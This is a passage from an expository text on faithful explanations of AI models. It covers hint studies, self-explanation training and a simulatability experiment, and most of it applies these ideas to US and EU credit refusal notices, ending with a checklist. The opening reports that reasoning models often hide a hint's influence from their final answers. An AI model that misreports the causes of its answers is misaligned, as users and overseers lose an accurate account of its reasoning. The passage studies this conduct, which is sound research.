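*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in the answer it gave the user. In 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither place. Someone who read only the answers would miss the hint's influence in about two-thirds of the cases.

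The strength of these tests is that the tester knows one cause of the answer, because the tester added it to the input. Like Rastogi's test, which supplied the fact a rejected candidate supposedly lacked, they compare the model's explanation with what happens when the input is actually changed. But they check for only one cause, and a model that mentioned the hint every time would get a perfect score, because the calculation leaves out cases where the hint made no difference. A simulation test can catch this fault, because a reader would wrongly expect removing the hint to change the answer in those cases too.

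Even when the reasoning leaves out the hint, its other statements may be true. *Thought Branches* raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. The reasoning could then accurately record the steps the model took without fully explaining why it took them.

Mayne and colleagues object mainly that capable models are misled by hints less and less often, which leaves few cases to study. Success with hints may also not carry over to ordinary questions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method that improved results by 35 points in tests with hints but by only 2 on more general questions.

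Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour in real conversations and changed the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. We would predict this drop if the names caused the mistake, but not if poor arithmetic did.

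They then tested whether three tools for reading a model's activations helped Claude Opus 4.8 predict which changes to a prompt would matter. Two were the sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders described earlier. None of the three led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone. The tools usually picked out both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among the changes that affected behaviour, the natural language descriptions included an explicit causal connection in only 0.6% of cases. This result doesn't apply to activation patching, which the researchers excluded because it would come too close to running the experiment.

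### Training models to predict interventions on themselves

Another approach is to train a model to explain itself, using the results of experiments as the right answers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first released in November 2025, trained models to answer three kinds of question:

- **Feature descriptions:** what kind of text makes a given direction in the model's activations active?
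- **Activation patching:** if we copy an activation from "Rome is the capital of" into a run on "Paris is the capital of", does the output change, and to what?
- **Input removal:** if we delete "Hint: B" from the question, does the answer change, and to what?

The answers to the last two questions come from interventions on the model. The feature descriptions are a less reliable standard, because the answers treated as correct are themselves automatically generated descriptions of sparse autoencoder features.

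Li and colleagues found that models generally learned to explain themselves better than other models learned to explain them. When trained to describe Llama-3.1-8B's features, a copy of that model scored 76 out of 100, Qwen3-8B scored 70, and a much larger Llama scored 64 to 74. But two closely related models scored 77, so the advantage may come from similar activations rather than anything unique to the model itself. Training also changes the model that gives the explanations, but not the model it describes.

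Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained models to predict the effects of changing a prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Training improved the predictions, including on kinds of conversation not seen in training, but only to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, a separate model given the same conversation. It is therefore still unclear whether models have useful private knowledge of their own workings. A developer who only wants good predictions may do just as well using another model.

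Full explanations from a model trained to write them helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims about changes to the prompt were often wrong.

### Predicting well with the wrong rule

The main objection to simulatability is that someone can predict a model without understanding what causes its outputs. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this. They asked 200 people to predict whether a simulated AI would put a wavy line in class A or class B. The AI put a line in A if one stretch of it had a peak and in B if that stretch had a valley. The position of the stretch varied between lines, and the rest of each line had similar peaks and valleys, so participants needed a heatmap to know where to look.

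Baer and colleagues shifted the heatmap so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the relevant stretch, and gave each participant one of these levels. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback, then 20 without. The table shows the results for the last 20, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right rule |
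|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants were clearly less accurate with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because the data are compatible with a loss of up to 15 points or a gain of about 2. The drop from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, probably because most people were already close to guessing. Every participant had a heatmap, so the study can't show whether the poor ones were useless or harmful. People were also bad judges of their own understanding, since 37% of those with the least correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

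When shown fully correct heatmaps, 23 people predicted at least 80% of the outputs. Only 12 of them could name the rule, while nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some may have learned the rule but been unable to put it into words, because abstract shapes are hard to describe. Others may have learned which highlighted shapes went with which class without realising what the AI was using.

The objection holds however well people express themselves. In the earlier example of two inputs that are always equal, someone who believes the model uses *x*₂ instead of *x*₁ will still predict its output correctly in every real case.

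The best reply is to choose test inputs on which the rival explanations lead to different predictions. Setting *x*₁ to 1 and *x*₂ to 0 exposes the mistake. On the interventionist account, a causal claim is about what such changes would do, so predicting their results tests it directly. This is a reason to include artificial inputs as well as the real records that Mayne and colleagues prefer. Real records avoid absurd cases, but they can't separate the effects of features that always occur together in the data.

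Changing the input isn't enough to test claims about internal steps. To tell apart the two adding networks described earlier, the predictor has to predict what would happen if someone copied an activation from one run to another, as in Li and colleagues' training. So simulatability is evidence of causal understanding only for the kinds of intervention the test includes.

The reply works less well when the gain is low, because a low gain doesn't show that an explanation is unfaithful. Baer and colleagues' best heatmaps marked exactly the right part of the line, but 28 of the 51 people who saw them predicted fewer than 80% of the outputs correctly. A faithful explanation can fail this test because the reader doesn't know how to use it.

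## Applying the definitions to a refused loan

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the "principal reasons". Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, and Regulation B sets out the details. The lender's letter, called an adverse action notice, contains a few short phrases such as "length of residence". In effect, it is a top-k list for someone who may want to dispute it. The lender has to decide what makes a reason "principal".

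### The US duty

Regulation B requires the reasons to be specific. A lender can't just tell applicants that they fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, explains the duty further in its official interpretation. The main points of the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* are these:

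- The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.
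- If one factor triggered an automatic refusal, the lender must name that factor.

The program described earlier checks for a delinquency first and stops if it finds one. Under the rule on automatic refusals, the notice must name the delinquency, even though recent inquiries would have led to the same refusal.

The CFPB describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons, though it doesn't require any particular method. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants.

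These two methods can produce notices that give different reasons. The additive lender computes *s* = −6 + 2*H* + 2*U* + 3*D* + 2.5*I* from a short credit history (*H*), high card use (*U*), a delinquency (*D*) and recent inquiries (*I*). The approved applicants closest to the cutoff have only *D* and *I*, and score −0.5. Compared with them, an applicant with all four marks does worse only on *H* and *U*, by 2 points each. If a tenth of all applicants have each mark, the same applicant does worse than the overall average by 2.7 points on *D*, 2.25 on *I*, and 1.8 each on *H* and *U*. A two-reason notice would therefore list *H* and *U* under the first method and *D* and *I* under the second.

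Both methods also require every factor to have its own points. The original credit model, *s* = −6 + 4*HU* + 3*D* + 2.5*I*, has no separate points for *H* or *U*, so a lender that uses it needs another way to choose.

The duty to give applicants accurate reasons has survived two recent changes in policy. The CFPB issued a circular in 2022 confirming that the duty applies equally to lenders who use complex algorithms, and another in 2023 on the use of its sample notices. It revoked both in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, and they now appear on its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. In April 2026, the bureau published a rule that took effect on 21 July. According to the GAO report *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), the rule changed the provisions on disparate impact (when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group), discouraging applicants, and special credit programs.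 Shanklin and colleagues point out that the notice requirements remain in place, as does the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

### Wells Fargo's procedure

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a way for lenders to choose the reasons when a model contains interactions. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure. It has four steps:

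1. Group features that measure much the same thing, such as several counts of late payments.
2. Choose a reference input that the lender would approve.
3. Divide the difference in log-odds between the two applications among the groups, using Shapley values.
4. Report the groups with the largest values.

The test used simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers with ten features. The lender in the test refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 25%. The reference input has the 75th-percentile value of every feature, and its chance of default is 1.6%. The table shows how much each group of features contributes to the difference between that figure and the chance of default for two refused applicants.

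| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of default | 29.4% | 85.8% |
| Age of credit history | 59.4% | 30.2% |
| Late payments | 0% | 75.7% |
| Credit inquiries | 36.2% | 0% |
| Balances | 3.9% | −5.5% |
| Share of credit in use | 0.5% | −0.3% |

Grouping makes the notice more useful. Without it, the second applicant's four largest attributions would include three measures of late payment, leaving only one place for anything else. But a group's Shapley value is generally not the sum of its members' values. For this applicant, the three separate values add up to 4.546, but the group's value is 4.476, so the lender has to recalculate with the groups in place.

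A group of features may also be too vague to serve as a reason. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of a group about revolving credit. A large value for the group doesn't show whether the problem was high utilization, a high balance or a low limit, and the applicant needs to know which of these entries to check.

Nair and colleagues argue that credit models should also respect obvious relationships between inputs and risk, so that more late payments never lower the predicted risk. This matters especially because a notice can list just "number of inquiries", and any reader will assume that fewer would have been better. In their test, a network with this constraint ranked new cases slightly better than one without it.

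### Choosing the approved applicant

Shanklin and colleagues ask which choices in the procedure the law supports. They identify two purposes behind the notices. Requiring lenders to explain their decisions makes them less likely to discriminate, and telling applicants where they fell short lets them correct errors or improve their record.

A reference input close to the approval line suits both the form of the question and the educational purpose. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused them rather than approved them, and comparing them with someone who barely passed shows what the applicant lacked. The first of the CFPB's two methods uses the same comparison.

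Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their example uses a much stronger applicant. The first applicant in the table has log-odds of −0.88, the approval line is at −1.10, and the reference is at −4.12. The applicant missed approval by about 0.22 points, but the procedure divides the applicant's full 3.24-point distance from the reference. More than nine-tenths of that distance lies beyond the approval line.

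In the credit model, choosing a different reference completely changes the notice. The approved applicants closest to the approval threshold all score −0.5. They have both *D* and *I*, and at most one of *H* and *U*. The table shows the refused applicant's Shapley values against each of them and against the clean record used earlier.

| Marks in the reference input | *H* | *U* | *D* | *I* | Reasons in the notice |
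|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | *D*, *I* |
| *D*, *I* | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | *H*, *U* |
| *H*, *D*, *I* | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | *U* |
| *U*, *D*, *I* | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | *H* |

Nair and colleagues mention that the nearest approved point differs from one applicant to the next, which makes the procedure harder to explain to many customers. The lender also estimates the approval line from data, so the line's exact position is uncertain. A lender could make the procedure easier to explain by publishing one rule for choosing the reference, such as averaging over applicants within half a point of the line.

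### Dividing a joint effect

The law gives much less guidance on the 4 points that *H* and *U* produce together. With a clean reference, each gets 2 points, and neither appears in a notice that lists two reasons. If the credit bureau has misreported the applicant's card use, correcting that one entry would win approval. But the notice names only the delinquency and the inquiries, so it gives the applicant no reason to check their card use.

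Shanklin and colleagues use this example to argue that the mathematical case for Shapley values isn't enough. Splitting a joint effect avoids counting the same points twice, which is a good reason to do it if the principal reasons are defined as the factors with the largest shares of the gap. Regulation B doesn't define them that way, and a notice doesn't report shares.

They don't conclude that lenders should rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. If a lender adds a single penalty for a delinquency, recent inquiries or both, an applicant with both would still face the penalty after correcting only one. The ranking would therefore attribute none of the penalty to either factor, whereas Shapley values would divide it between them.

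Choosing a reference near the line doesn't reliably solve the problem with card use. The notice includes card use when the reference is the approved applicant with only *D* and *I*. But if the lender uses the approved applicant with *U*, *D* and *I*, who is just as close to the line, card use gets no points and the notice names only the short history. The lender therefore has to justify both its choice of reference and the way it divides joint effects.

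### The notices compared

Each definition of an explanation leads to a different notice for the same refusal.

| Definition | What the notice would contain | Whom it serves best |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, clean reference | Delinquency; recent inquiries | A lender that wants one comparison for everyone |
| Shapley values, reference with *D* and *I* | Short credit history; high card use | An applicant looking for an error |
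| One counterfactual explanation | "We would have approved you with lower card use" | An applicant who can make that change |
| All minimal change sets | Short history, or high card use, or delinquency and inquiries together | An applicant choosing what to correct |
| Minimal sufficient sets | Short history and high card use, with either a delinquency or recent inquiries | An auditor checking the lender's rule |

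A contrastive explanation adds nothing here, because approval is the only alternative to refusal.

With only four marks, the lender could name all of them and stay within the CFPB's suggested limit, which a lender with twenty features couldn't do. Given all four, the applicant would check every entry but wouldn't know that correcting the delinquency alone is useless.

The lender's interests differ from the applicant's. A fixed reference is easy for the lender to administer and to defend as equal treatment, but disclosing the minimal sufficient sets comes close to publishing the lender's rule, which competitors could copy and applicants could try to get around.

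An auditor needs more than any of these notices provides. Suppose a lender illegally adds 1 point to the score of everyone in a protected group. The lender refuses an applicant from that group who has only a delinquency and recent inquiries and scores 0.5, but lends to an otherwise identical applicant from outside the group, who scores −0.5. With a clean reference, the Shapley values for the refused applicant are 3 for the delinquency, 2.5 for the inquiries and 1 for group membership, so a notice that gives the top two reasons omits group membership. If the reference is instead the otherwise identical applicant, group membership accounts for the whole 1-point difference. But the lender chooses the reference, so the auditor has to be able to run the model.

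For an ordinary refusal, a sensible compromise is to list first any factor that, if corrected alone, would have led to approval, and then fill the remaining places with the factors that have the largest Shapley values. The applicant's notice would name the short history and the card use, followed by the delinquency and the inquiries. At the lender with a single penalty, no single correction would lead to approval, so all the places would be filled by Shapley value, and the notice would still name the delinquency and the inquiries.

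### The European rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and lets anyone subject to one ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on what that phrase means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

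The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form she could understand. It disagreed with an expert appointed by a Viennese court, who thought she should receive the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough.

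The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The lender could tell the refused applicant that it would have approved the loan without the high card use, but that removing only the delinquency would not have changed the decision. A list of Shapley values alone doesn't contain this information.

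However, the judgment leaves the national court to decide whether such a statement is enough. It also doesn't specify which changes the lender must describe or how many, so a lender could describe a difficult change and omit an easy one. The applicant has some protection against wrong entries, because a separate part of the same article gives them access to the data itself.

A lender can't refuse to explain a decision just because it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. The judgment therefore rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

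Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act creates a further right to an explanation of decisions that a lender or other user bases on certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision need not be fully automated, but it must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The lender must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Explaining the system's role means describing the process, including what any human reviewer did with the score. "Main elements" is about as vague as "principal reasons", and the article doesn't mention reference inputs, joint effects or changes that would have reversed the decision.

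It is also unclear whether applicants can use this right yet. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The amending regulation of July 2026 postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for this class of system. Article 86 is not in that chapter, but the postponed sections include Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk, so a lender could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until then. Private lenders' systems already in use before that date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so some existing credit models may remain outside the rules for longer.

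### A checklist for writing or auditing the notice

1. Find out which stage refused the application. If a single factor triggered an automatic refusal, name it. If both a model and a person assessed the application, take the reasons from the stage that the applicant failed, or from both if both contributed.
2. Save the model, the applicant's data, the score and the approval line, so that an auditor can rerun the decision.
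3. Decide what the notice claims. It may list the factors with the largest shares of a gap, or those whose correction would have changed the decision.
4. Group features that measure the same thing, then find the specific entry in each group that counted against the applicant.
5. Choose an approved reference input near the line, using the same rule for everyone. Repeat the calculation with a second reference and see whether the reasons change.
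6. Correct each entry alone and rerun the model. If no single correction brings approval, try pairs and then larger sets.
7. Put factors that could have reversed the decision alone at the top of the list, and fill the other places with the largest attributions.
8. Change each protected characteristic that the model receives, however low it ranks, and rerun the model. If the score changes, stop and refer the case to the lawyers, because better wording can't fix the decision. Check separately for features that stand in for a characteristic the model doesn't receive.
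9. Write no more than about four specific reasons, in words that the applicant can match to entries in their record. For an EU applicant, add which data the model used and at least one change that would have led to approval, and make clear when changes work only together.
10. Give the notice to someone who hasn't seen the model and ask them which corrections would win approval. Rewrite it if their answers don't match the results from step 6.
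11. Keep the groups, the reference input and the test results with the notice, and be ready to show them to a regulator or court.
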